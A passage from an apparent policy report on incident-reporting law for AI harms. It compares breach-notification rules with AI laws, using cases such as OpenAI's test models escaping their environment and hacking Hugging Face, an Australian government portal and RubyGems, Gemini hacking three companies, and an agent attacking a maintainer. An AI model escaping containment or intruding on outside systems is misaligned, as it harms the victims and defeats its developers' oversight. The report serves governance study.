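Even so, state officials described the intrusion in the language of breach law. In a joint letter of 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, opened an investigation into what his office called a "Massive Artificial Intelligence Data Breach". The phrase comes from the full title of his office's press release, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), which does not otherwise mention personal data.

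Marshall is investigating under Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) makes 16 requests, including requests for details of the safety measures around the test and the names of employees who had raised concerns. None of the requests mentions personal information or notices to consumers. Marshall could still bring a claim about notification, because Alabama enforces its breach law through the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, but the subpoena is mainly about how OpenAI tests its models.

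### The legal aftermath

On 21 August, a month after the intrusion, OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, while new models are being trained and evaluated (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Both examples match the July event, and neither requires that anyone be injured.

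OpenAI may have made the request partly out of self-interest. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and an expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that costly new safeguards could help the company keep its lead over competitors.

In October, the EU's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The office asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. Some lawyers say the research exemption excludes such testing from the Act, a reading the office is evidently prepared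 to contest.

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A decision could settle how Article 2(8) applies to escaped models, subject to any appeal to the EU's courts.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and of deceiving the public about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

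None of the claims that the Associated Press describes is for failure to report under SB 53, which is consistent with the state's view that the event fell below the threshold. So California can sue a developer over an event that its reporting law did not require the developer to disclose, but the attorney general must first learn of the event some other way.

Two days after Bonta filed the suit, the state recommended changes to the law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists expanded incident reporting among the proposals, along with independent testing during a model's development and state power to order emergency shutdowns. The Government Operations Agency wrote the proposals after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53 reports. The proposals have no effect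 until the legislature acts on them.

### What the case shows about triggers

By 20 July, OpenAI had good reason to think that its models had left their test environment and compromised another company. A strict reporting trigger for unauthorized intrusions would have applied at once. To decide whether the existing laws applied, OpenAI had to consider whether its models had deceived it, whether a catastrophe had become materially more likely, and whether the EU exempts a test that combines a released model with an unreleased one.

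Arnold and Llerena object that a law should not make developers establish this kind of information before they report, because incident reports are supposed to produce it. They would require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody is harmed. But they warn that loss of control and deception are hard to prove, and that other events should also count. This intrusion was easier to prove because both companies could reconstruct it from their records.

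A company can report an intrusion only after noticing it, and a strict reporting trigger for such intrusions would not by itself have helped OpenAI notice this one sooner. Six days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI detected the activity that led it to discover the intrusion, though it acknowledges in its technical report that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

The case also makes voluntary disclosure look quicker than it often is. OpenAI announced its models' role two days after noticing the activity, but Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public and informed law enforcement. Other victims heard much later. One of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering this to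 tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. They add that Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

All of these events were intrusions with an identifiable victim and a date, so they don't show how a trigger would work for a chatbot that gives harmful medical advice. They are also poor evidence of how many reports a strict trigger would produce. California's announcement mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. An agency could easily handle dozens of reports, but that count includes only the escapes that somebody noticed.

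## Harms with no lost records, victim list or date

When OpenAI's models broke into a company in July 2026, the victim and the dates were known, so the intrusion at least resembled a data breach. Many harms from AI have no known victim or date.

The drafters of breach laws could assume five things, all of which hold in the clothing shop's case. The intruder copied a defined object, a file of listed data. The file names a countable set of people. The copying happened on a specific date. The shop, which must send the notices, has the customers' addresses. And a customer who gets a notice can act on it, for example by cancelling the card.

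### Which AI incidents fit

The following are five possible AI incidents. A thief copies a model's weights. A chatbot tells a woman with a dangerous headache to take a painkiller and go to bed. People use an image generator to make sexual deepfakes of real people in bulk. A man comes to depend on a chatbot for nearly all his companionship. Every copy of a model wrongly states that a certain blood-pressure drug is safe to take with a certain antibiotic.

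| Incident | Defined object? | Countable people? | Date? | Does the developer have their addresses? | Can they act on a notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong medical answer | No | Yes, one | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, if it comes quickly |
| Deepfakes in bulk | Yes, but someone must classify it | With difficulty | A period | Sometimes | To a limited extent |
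| Emotional dependence | No | Only by estimate | No | Usually | Unclear |
| Flaw in every copy | Yes, the model version | No | Several possible dates | Only those of direct customers | Yes |

A legislature could list model weights as easily as it lists Social Security numbers. It could also list images, but somebody would have to decide which ones count. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted images that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) used a different test and found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images it examined. The headache advice is harder to classify, because the same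 words would be right for most people with a headache. Emotional dependence leaves a legislature no object to list, because each message the man receives may be harmless by itself.

The number of victims is uncertain even when the images are public, because one woman may appear in hundreds of them. The available figures are counts of images, and they vary. Oh found about 6,700 images an hour over one day. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), gives about 3 million images between 29 December and 9 January, including 23,000 that probably show minors. That is more than 10,000 an hour, so either the counts use different definitions or Oh chose a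 quieter day.

For mental-health crises among chatbot users, the developer has only estimates. OpenAI published some in October 2025, and the newsletter Platformer converted them into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users:

| Sign, in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
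| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Everyone in the shop's file is a victim of the breach. But many of the 560,000 would have been ill even if they had never used a chatbot, since nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness each year, so the percentages don't show how many people ChatGPT made worse.

Dates are also hard to assign. An agency could treat the Grok images as one incident lasting twelve days or as three million separate incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsettled question. It also notes that the European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's start and end dates without defining them, so the end could be the day the provider repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. The drug error could have started when the developer released the model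 or when the first patient took both drugs, and the lonely man's dependence has no start date at all. OpenAI says some risks become clear only over time, from signs spread across many messages.

X could probably have contacted many of the deepfake victims, because users often altered pictures that people had posted of themselves, but a company that sold only an image generator could not have. The developer of the model with the drug error can write to the clinics and software firms that pay for access, but it doesn't know who their patients are.

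A warning would help the woman with the headache if it reached her that night. A deepfake victim can ask for the image to be removed, though copies may survive. The public can do nothing about stolen weights, but an agency could warn other developers and watch for attacks. A letter telling a man that he seems too attached to a chatbot might do no good. OpenAI responded to its own findings by training the model to recognise distress better, expanding access to crisis hotlines and adding reminders to take breaks. For most of these incidents, it is therefore more useful to send a report to an authority or a company that can change the system than to the person harmed.

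### Ten incidents tested against eight criteria

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, tested a set of rules on real incidents, including the Grok images and psychological harm from chatbots. They were deciding which incidents call for coordination between governments, which is a higher bar than a report to one state agency. They began with 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI laws, incident databases and other industries, and kept eight:

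1. Did an AI system help cause the incident?
2. Is the incident within scope, or does it belong to an excluded field such as military use?
3. Is it one of three emergencies: expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a dangerous model's weights, or a system escaping its developer's control?
4. Is it part of a pattern of related incidents?
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, and how severe is that harm on a five-level scale?
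6. Is the harm crossing borders, or does containing it require action abroad?
7. Is any of the harm irreversible, with consequences in other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness other systems may share?

The researchers discard an incident that fails either of the first two questions. They escalate any of the three emergencies at once, and any incident at level 4 or 5 on the severity scale. They can still escalate a less severe incident under the sixth or seventh criterion. For a near miss, they issue at most an alert, which passes on information or offers support.

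| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Grok users made sexual deepfakes in bulk | Escalate | Harm across borders |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
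| A coding agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Could be severe if many agents did it |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the shooting |
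| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign using AI-generated news | Escalate | Combined severity |
| A Russian network planted disinformation for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate | Combined severity |

Ten incidents is a small sample, and the researchers picked them to cover particular risks and difficult cases. The tenth is also part of the ninth. Half of them escalated, but that doesn't show how many real incidents would. The scores also depend on judgement, as the researchers acknowledge. Their results table gives the Grok images together a severity of 3 out of 5, but their discussion gives the same images 4 or 5. They also call 6,700 images an hour the peak, although Oh measured only one day. The test is more useful for showing where the rules are hard to apply.

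The upper levels of the severity scale describe tangible damage, so distress and humiliation tend to score low, and the scale makes no adjustment when the victims are children. The Grok case escalated mainly because regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations. A similar volume of images confined to one country might not have escalated.

From the test and a comparison with existing rules, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead authorities to miss incidents:

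- The rule requires confirmed harm, as SB 53 does even for stolen weights.
- The rule assesses each incident separately. One Grok image might score only 2 or 3, and SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm applies to a single incident, with no provision for adding related ones together.
- The rule uses legal terms that nobody can test quickly. Under the EU's definition, a developer may have to work out in the middle of an emergency whether its system has infringed fundamental-rights law.
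- The rule assumes a discrete event, while the harm is continuous.

### Standing conditions

A standing condition is a continuing low-level harm spread over many people, with no single event or date. Gomez and colleagues use psychological harm from chatbots as their main example. They write that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This understates OpenAI's estimates, which are 0.07% for psychosis and mania alone and a separate 0.15% for users who express suicidal intent.

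An Anthropic study by Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's sense of reality, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and mild cases between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The study measured the potential for harm because Anthropic could not see what happened to the users afterwards.

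A trigger designed for events doesn't work here. The developer must report every week for as long as the chatbot exists if continuing harm in several countries is enough, but never reports if the law requires a distinct event. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the share showing signs of psychosis or mania was still 0.07%, the number of people showing them had risen by 70,000 since October, without a malfunction or a particular day on which something went wrong.

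Some of the worst results of a standing condition are events with a victim and a date, such as a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. Families have sued over such deaths, and a law could require developers to report each one they learn of. But it is often impossible to tell whether one person would have died without the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues suggest testing instead whether a certain pattern of conversation produces harm more often than the background rate. That comparison requires data on all users, which reports of individual deaths don't provide.

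### Grouping and tolerance rules from finance

Financial regulators have long dealt with small failures that add up. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on computer failures in finance, firms must group related incidents that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues report that the rules use a rolling six-month window and compare the combined impact with numerical thresholds. A failure of a critical service can count as major if it meets several of these:

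- it affects more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients
- it lasts longer than 24 hours
- it affects at least two EU countries
- it costs more than €100,000

A similar rule would suit the drug error. In an invented example, 40 clinics in three countries each have one patient who takes both drugs and faints, all within two months. Every patient recovers by the next day, so no clinic considers its case serious. If the law grouped cases involving the same model version and set a threshold of 25 patients, the 40 cases would count as one reportable incident.

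Gomez and colleagues propose a window of about 30 days for incidents with a shared technical cause, 60 for similar uses of different systems and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. The Russian influence campaign showed that if too much time passes between two incidents, the chain breaks, and their rules provide no way to reopen it when later evidence connects them.

Grouping doesn't help with emotional dependence, because there are no separate incidents to group. For this harm, Gomez and colleagues draw on how financial firms and regulators treat fraud. Banks always lose some money to fraud, so they compare losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Applied to AI, this tolerance monitoring would require a developer to report an abnormal change in the rate of a harm.

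Suppose 0.10% of a companion chatbot's users show signs of crisis in a normal week, and its developer must report if the rate stays above 0.13% for two consecutive weeks.

| Week (invented figures) | Users | Users showing signs of crisis | Rate | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10,000 | 0.100% | No |
| 2 | 12 million | 12,000 | 0.100% | No |
| 3, after an update | 12 million | 16,800 | 0.140% | Not yet |
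| 4 | 12.5 million | 18,125 | 0.145% | Yes |

In week 2, the number of people in crisis rises by 2,000 only because the chatbot has more users. In week 4, the rule requires the developer to report, which gives a continuous harm a date and lets the agency ask what the update changed.

A trigger based on increases over a baseline could treat 10,000 people in crisis every week as normal. A chatbot that had harmed its users since its launch would have a high baseline and might never exceed it. If the developer recalculated the baseline every month, a rate growing by 3% a month could also double in two years without triggering a report. A regulator could deal with both problems by setting a fixed ceiling and requiring developers to report the rate at regular intervals.

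Measurement is a harder problem, because a developer will record more distress if it improves its detection and less if it narrows its definition. OpenAI and Anthropic already measure overlapping but different things. Gomez and colleagues therefore want common categories first, then continuous monitoring, and only then thresholds.

A rate also needs a reliable measure of use. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) could compare incidents involving self-driving cars with miles driven because California keeps mileage records. For deepfakes, they had to estimate use from the number of people who had bookmarked the software on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Tolerance monitoring is therefore more practical for a chatbot whose developer can count its users than for software that anyone can download. Abraham, Chen and colleagues concluded that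 statistical models alone could not establish the state of a risk, and that expert panels should use the data to declare, for example, whether a harm is expanding rapidly or has become endemic.

### Borrowed reporting channels

A government without an AI reporting law might take reports of AI incidents through a channel it already has. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the EU and nineteen countries, none of them home to a frontier developer by the paper's definition. Ten of the twenty impose no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. India, Israel and South Korea mostly use existing channels, such as those for cyberattacks, financial crime and privacy breaches.

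Borrowing an existing channel is practical because the regulator already has powers over the companies, and the companies know where to send a report. But the channel keeps the trigger that its drafters wrote for another purpose. As Schwab and colleagues point out, an AI incident with no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may trigger no duty to report, however severe it is. A cyberattack channel might cover the theft of model weights, but neither it nor a privacy channel would cover the drug error.

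Governments that borrow an existing reporting channel for AI incidents can change what triggers a report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. India has added AI-assisted exploitation to the events that companies must report to its cybersecurity agency within six hours. But the channel still covers only the organisations it covered before. South Korea's reporting rule applies to financial companies, so it does not cover a chatbot that harms its users at home. The rule is also voluntary, like most of the borrowed arrangements in the survey.

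### Who should report

Breach laws already handle one common case in which the party that discovers a breach may not know whom it affects. Companies often store customer data with a contractor. Under the GDPR, a contractor that discovers a breach must tell the company, which then notifies the authority and, if necessary, the customers. This works because the two have a contract and the company knows whose data it is.

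With AI, the clinic that sees a harm may have no connection with the developer that can find its cause. Gomez and colleagues describe a related problem, "detection asymmetry", in which developers are almost the only ones who can see most hazards early but have the least incentive to report them. Developers' automated monitoring also misses many incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

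Each party should report what it can see. Developers would report stolen weights, flaws in a model version and abnormal rates of harm. Clinics and other organisations that use AI professionally would report injuries and name the model if they know it. Patients, relatives and doctors could report voluntarily. The EU's rule that users of high-risk systems must inform the provider is a partial version of this.

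One drawback is that a small clinic may not know which model its software runs on. Its supplier would have to tell it the model version, and the agency would have to accept reports without proof of the cause. Another drawback is that the agency would receive several reports of the same incident, though it could use the duplicates to connect a patient's injury with a flaw in a developer's model.

Someone has to connect reports from different organisations to detect these harms. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in their survey covers only what one organisation controls, and that no law they surveyed creates a body to combine reports across developers. Forty clinics could therefore report forty fainting patients to three national authorities without anyone noticing the pattern.

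Even by combining developers' reports, an agency would still miss some harms. The Russian influence campaign produced no signal in any developer's systems, according to Gomez and colleagues. Intelligence agencies, journalists and groups that audit the media uncovered it, so an agency trying to catch the next such campaign would need a way to hear from them too.

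## Who decides whether an event must be reported

Often only the developer knows what its model has done, so under the AI laws the developer decides whether it must report the event. Breach laws also leave this decision to the company that had the breach.

Self-assessment, in which the organisation decides whether its own event must be reported, is hard to avoid because the organisation holds the logs and an authority cannot examine an event it has never heard of. But the organisation also has the most to lose from a report. If the legal test is vague, even an honest manager can convince himself that no report is required.

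Breach laws handle this decision in three ways. US securities law makes companies apply a test based on what investors would want to know. US health law presumes that an exposure is reportable unless the organisation can show otherwise. Other laws leave the decision with the organisation but require it to record its reasons or tell the authority that it has decided not to notify.

### Materiality in US securities law

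Listed US companies announce important events on Form 8-K, where Item 1.05 covers material cybersecurity incidents. Companies must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business.

The Supreme Court set the test of materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), which held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For uncertain events, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) added that a company must weigh the probability against the size of the effect. If a cyberattack gives a manufacturer a one-in-ten chance of losing a $500 million contract, the manufacturer may have to disclose the attack even though it will probably keep the contract.

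The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chose not to set a dollar threshold. It told companies to consider damage to their reputation and customer relationships as well as financial losses, and to resolve doubts in favour of investors.

An advantage of this test is that it doesn't depend on what the company's managers think is important. A court can ask years later what a reasonable investor would have wanted to know. But the test protects investors rather than victims, and its result depends on the company's size. An intrusion that costs $5 million could be material to a small software firm but not to a large bank, even if it harms the same number of customers. When Google's Gemini model hacked three companies, the event may have mattered a great deal to them, but it probably wouldn't have been material to shareholders in Google's parent company, which takes in hundreds of billions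 of dollars a year.

Companies have made few filings under the rule. Between December 2023 and early 2025, 54 companies filed 80 Forms 8-K about cybersecurity incidents, and only 26 of the filings used Item 1.05, according to compliancehub.wiki's *SEC cybersecurity rules*. Some of those 26 concerned incidents the company had not found to be material. Microsoft used Item 1.05 in January 2024 to disclose that Russian state hackers had read its executives' email, but said the attack had not had a material impact on its operations. In May 2024, a senior SEC official asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents and to report others under Item 8.01, which is for voluntary announcements.

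Twenty-six filings in over a year is a small number for several thousand listed companies. Perhaps few attacks are large enough to matter to investors, or perhaps companies have been too quick to judge attacks immaterial. The count doesn't show which, because nobody outside the companies sees the incidents they judged immaterial.

The SEC has sometimes challenged what companies told investors. In October 2024, it fined four technology companies a total of about $7 million for misleading statements about intrusions linked to the SolarWinds hack. Unisys, which paid $4 million of this, had described the risk of an attack as hypothetical when it knew it had suffered two.

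The future of Item 1.05 has since become uncertain, which LexBlog attributes to the appointment of Paul Atkins as SEC chair in April 2025, a new Republican majority on the commission and industry efforts to repeal the rule. The two Republican commissioners in office in 2023 had opposed it. In May 2025, five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC to rescind it (freewritings.law, *SIFMA and other industry groups petition SEC for rescission*, 2025). In November 2025, the SEC dropped its lawsuit against SolarWinds itself.

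The same five associations wrote again on 10 April 2026. According to Gharia (2026), in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, they asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it significantly, and to protect companies from liability for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity. The letter itself, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), requests the same changes for foreign companies listed in the United States. Without Item 1.05, companies would still be liable for misleading investors but would no longer have the specific duty to announce a material attack.

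### The HIPAA presumption

Under the US health department's 2009 rule, a hospital or insurer had to notify patients only if an exposure posed "a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm" to them. In 2013, the department replaced this test with the current one, which presumes a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that someone has compromised the information.

The organisation must consider at least four factors:

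- what information was exposed, and how easily someone could identify the patients from it
- who used or received it
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk, for example by getting a reliable promise that the recipient destroyed it

Suppose a clinic mails 300 patients' test results to the wrong address and gets no reply. Under the 2009 rule, it could have reasoned that, with no evidence of misuse, there was no significant risk of harm. Under the 2013 rule, that lack of evidence is a reason to notify, because the clinic does not know who opened the envelope or what happened to the contents and so cannot show that the probability of compromise is low. If the address belonged to another clinic, which returned the envelope unopened, the first clinic could probably show that the probability was low.

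The department gave two main reasons for the change. It had heard that the harm test was too subjective and would lead organisations to different conclusions about similar events. It also recognised that some might have read the test as setting a much higher threshold than it intended. The new factors concern what happened to the information, which an organisation can investigate, rather than how a patient might later suffer.

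The department also rejected the strict trigger some commenters wanted, because some exposures are too inconsequential to justify a letter. It did allow organisations to notify without doing the assessment.

The hospital still decides whether to report under this rule, and it could write a self-serving assessment. But it must write one and keep it for six years, so an investigator can later compare its reasoning with the evidence. A hospital with no assessment on file has broken the rule even if the exposure did no harm.

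### Recording a decision not to notify

State breach laws differ on whether an organisation must give notice when it is unsure of the risk. Dempsey notes that Vermont requires notice unless the organisation establishes that misuse is "not reasonably possible". New Hampshire requires notice if the organisation cannot reach a conclusion. Alabama and Idaho require notice only after a finding that harm is reasonably likely, so an inconclusive investigation there does not trigger it.

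Alaska requires an organisation to notify the attorney general when it decides *not* to tell consumers about a breach because harm is unlikely. The attorney general therefore learns of the decisions that most need a second opinion, whereas in most states the attorney general hears about the breaches that companies consider serious enough to disclose. Florida similarly requires a company to send the state its written finding that a breach is harmless.

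Article 33(5) of the GDPR requires organisations to record every breach, including the facts, its effects and what they did in response. The EU's data protection authorities also recommend recording the reasons for any decision not to report.

Authorities have enforced this duty. In December 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a breach late and documenting it inadequately. In December 2024, it fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €251 million over a 2018 breach, including €3 million for poor documentation.

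But both companies had reported their breaches, so the authority already knew which records to check. A record is less useful when the authority has no reason to ask for it, and an organisation that wants to hide a breach can also leave it out of the record.

### Evidence that companies withhold

Nobody can count the breaches that companies have successfully hidden, but researchers can study hidden breaches that later came out. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks that listed US companies disclosed themselves with attacks that they withheld until someone outside the company discovered them.

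Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month the news came out if the company had disclosed the attack, and by about 3.6% if it had withheld it. The researchers conclude that managers tend to disclose minor attacks and withhold severe ones. They also estimate from the two price reactions that managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened.

The price difference has other possible causes. Investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack, since managers who hid one problem may be hiding others. Outsiders are also more likely to discover large attacks than small ones, so companies may have hidden many minor attacks that never reached the sample. Some companies may not have known about an attack until an outsider found it. Still, the findings are hard to reconcile with companies reliably disclosing the attacks that mattered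 most to investors before Item 1.05.

Uber concealed a 2016 breach. Late that year, two hackers downloaded data on 57 million of its passengers and drivers, including the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 American drivers, and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

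The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach when Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, learned of the new one. He had testified to the commission just days before. Uber told neither the commission nor the drivers about the new breach. A new chief executive disclosed it in November 2017, about a year after it happened.

Uber didn't face a difficult judgement under the breach laws, because a name with a driver's licence number is on every state's list of personal information and California's trigger is strict. Uber hid the breach anyway, so a clear trigger doesn't stop a company from concealing an event. But it makes the concealment much easier to punish, because the company can't claim to have made a reasonable judgement. Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with all fifty states and the District of Columbia. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan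 of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge later sentenced him to three years' probation.

### Concealment and ignorance

An authority that discovers an unreported breach has to work out whether the company hid it or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme (2016) made this problem the centre of a mathematical model in *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*. It is a principal–agent model, meaning that one party, here the regulator, tries to influence another whose actions it cannot fully observe. In outline, it works as follows:

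1. The regulator requires companies to report breaches, and sets the penalty for failing to.
2. Each company decides how much to spend on security, which affects how likely a breach is.
3. A company that has a breach may or may not find out about it.
4. A company that knows of a breach decides whether to report it. The report costs the company something, while much of the benefit goes to others, whom the authority can warn.
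5. The regulator audits companies and penalises any that have an unreported breach.

A regulator may be unable to distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that did not know about it. Suppose auditors find traces of an intruder on the servers of two retailers, neither of which filed a report. One retailer's security team saw the alarm and kept quiet, while the other's had no alarm. The auditors find the same evidence in both cases, so the regulator penalises both or neither.

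Companies that know about a breach will hide it if the penalty is low, but a penalty high enough to make them report also falls on companies that were honestly unaware of a breach. Those companies can reduce their risk of being penalized only by spending more on security and detection, possibly more than the extra protection is worth to society. Laube and Böhme find that it may be hard to set a penalty at which mandatory reporting does more good than harm, even under optimistic assumptions about how much the reports reduce losses.

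The model is theoretical, and real investigators sometimes have better evidence than the auditors in the model. When Uber hid a breach, it left behind a payment, signed agreements and witnesses. But a company that hides a breach by doing nothing may leave no such evidence.

Some breach laws don't accept ignorance as an excuse. Indiana's law applies when a company "should have known" that a breach could cause harm, and the HIPAA rules treat a breach as discovered once a reasonably diligent organisation would have known of it. The regulator then doesn't have to prove what anyone knew. This standard can be harsh on a careful company that was unlucky, but a law that punishes only companies that knowingly stay silent is worse, because it rewards them for not investigating.

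### When it pays to report

The incentive can be written as an inequality. Let *C* be what a report would cost the company, *F* the penalty for failing to report, and *p* the probability that the authority discovers the silence and successfully penalises it. A company that cares only about money gains by reporting only if

*C* < *p* × *F*

If an unreported event has a 40% chance of coming to light, and the authority then has a 50% chance of proving that the company had a duty to report it, *p* is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. The table applies this to a developer with an assumed worldwide turnover of $50 billion a year, using the maximum penalty under each law.

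| Law | Maximum penalty (*F*) | Reporting pays only if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | $200,000 |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | $600,000 |
| GDPR, 2% of turnover | $1 billion | $200 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $300 million |

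The maximum fine under the AI Act is 1,500 times California's. If a report would cost this developer $10 million in legal fees, lost customers and a delayed product, a $1 million fine could not make reporting worthwhile even if the state were certain to find out. With the AI Act's maximum fine, a less than 1% chance of detection would be enough.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because authorities rarely impose the maximum fine. Twitter's fine, for example, was far below 2% of its turnover. The comparison also leaves out other consequences of not reporting, including lawsuits, the loss of customers' trust and criminal charges like those against Sullivan. Uber's settlement was larger than any fine available under the American AI laws. Many managers would also obey the law without weighing the consequences.

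The cost of reporting also depends on how the authority treats companies that come forward. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office and may now face a formal investigation over it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the company could be accused of failing to assess risks properly during internal research. An authority shouldn't have to overlook a failure because the company reported it, but other developers will notice if reporting mainly gets a company into trouble. A smaller fine for companies that report promptly would lower *C* without weakening the duty to prevent incidents.

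### The RubyGems incident

On 12 May 2026, a security specialist disclosed an attack on RubyGems, a public registry where programmers download Ruby code packages. The maintainers suspended new registrations for about four days. Nobody publicly connected the attack with an AI company until September, when researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx published evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

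| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May | Agents upload the earliest package |
| 11–12 May | Agents submit more than 2,000 packages |
| 26–27 May | Five more packages follow |
| 18 June | Agents upload another 83 |
| 11 September | The researchers publish their report |
| 18 September | Euractiv reports that OpenAI has filed no formal report with the AI Office |

The dates of the uploads come from The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026). The researchers' evidence was circumstantial but fairly strong. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and the agents active in June had opened 49 of the same files as the agents that had earlier turned a dormant German-language wiki into a message board. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

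Kovacs (2026) writes in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that OpenAI was investigating the researchers' report in mid-September. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had used the registry, but said they had done so for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws, Euractiv reports.

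The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, which had not submitted a formal report. OpenAI may not have broken the law, because the event may not have been a serious incident. The published facts include no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or obvious breach of fundamental rights. The maintainers lost several days' work and had to close registrations, but this probably does not amount to serious harm to property. If the agents were part of an internal test, OpenAI could also rely on the Act's research exemption. California's law would not have applied, since nobody was hurt.

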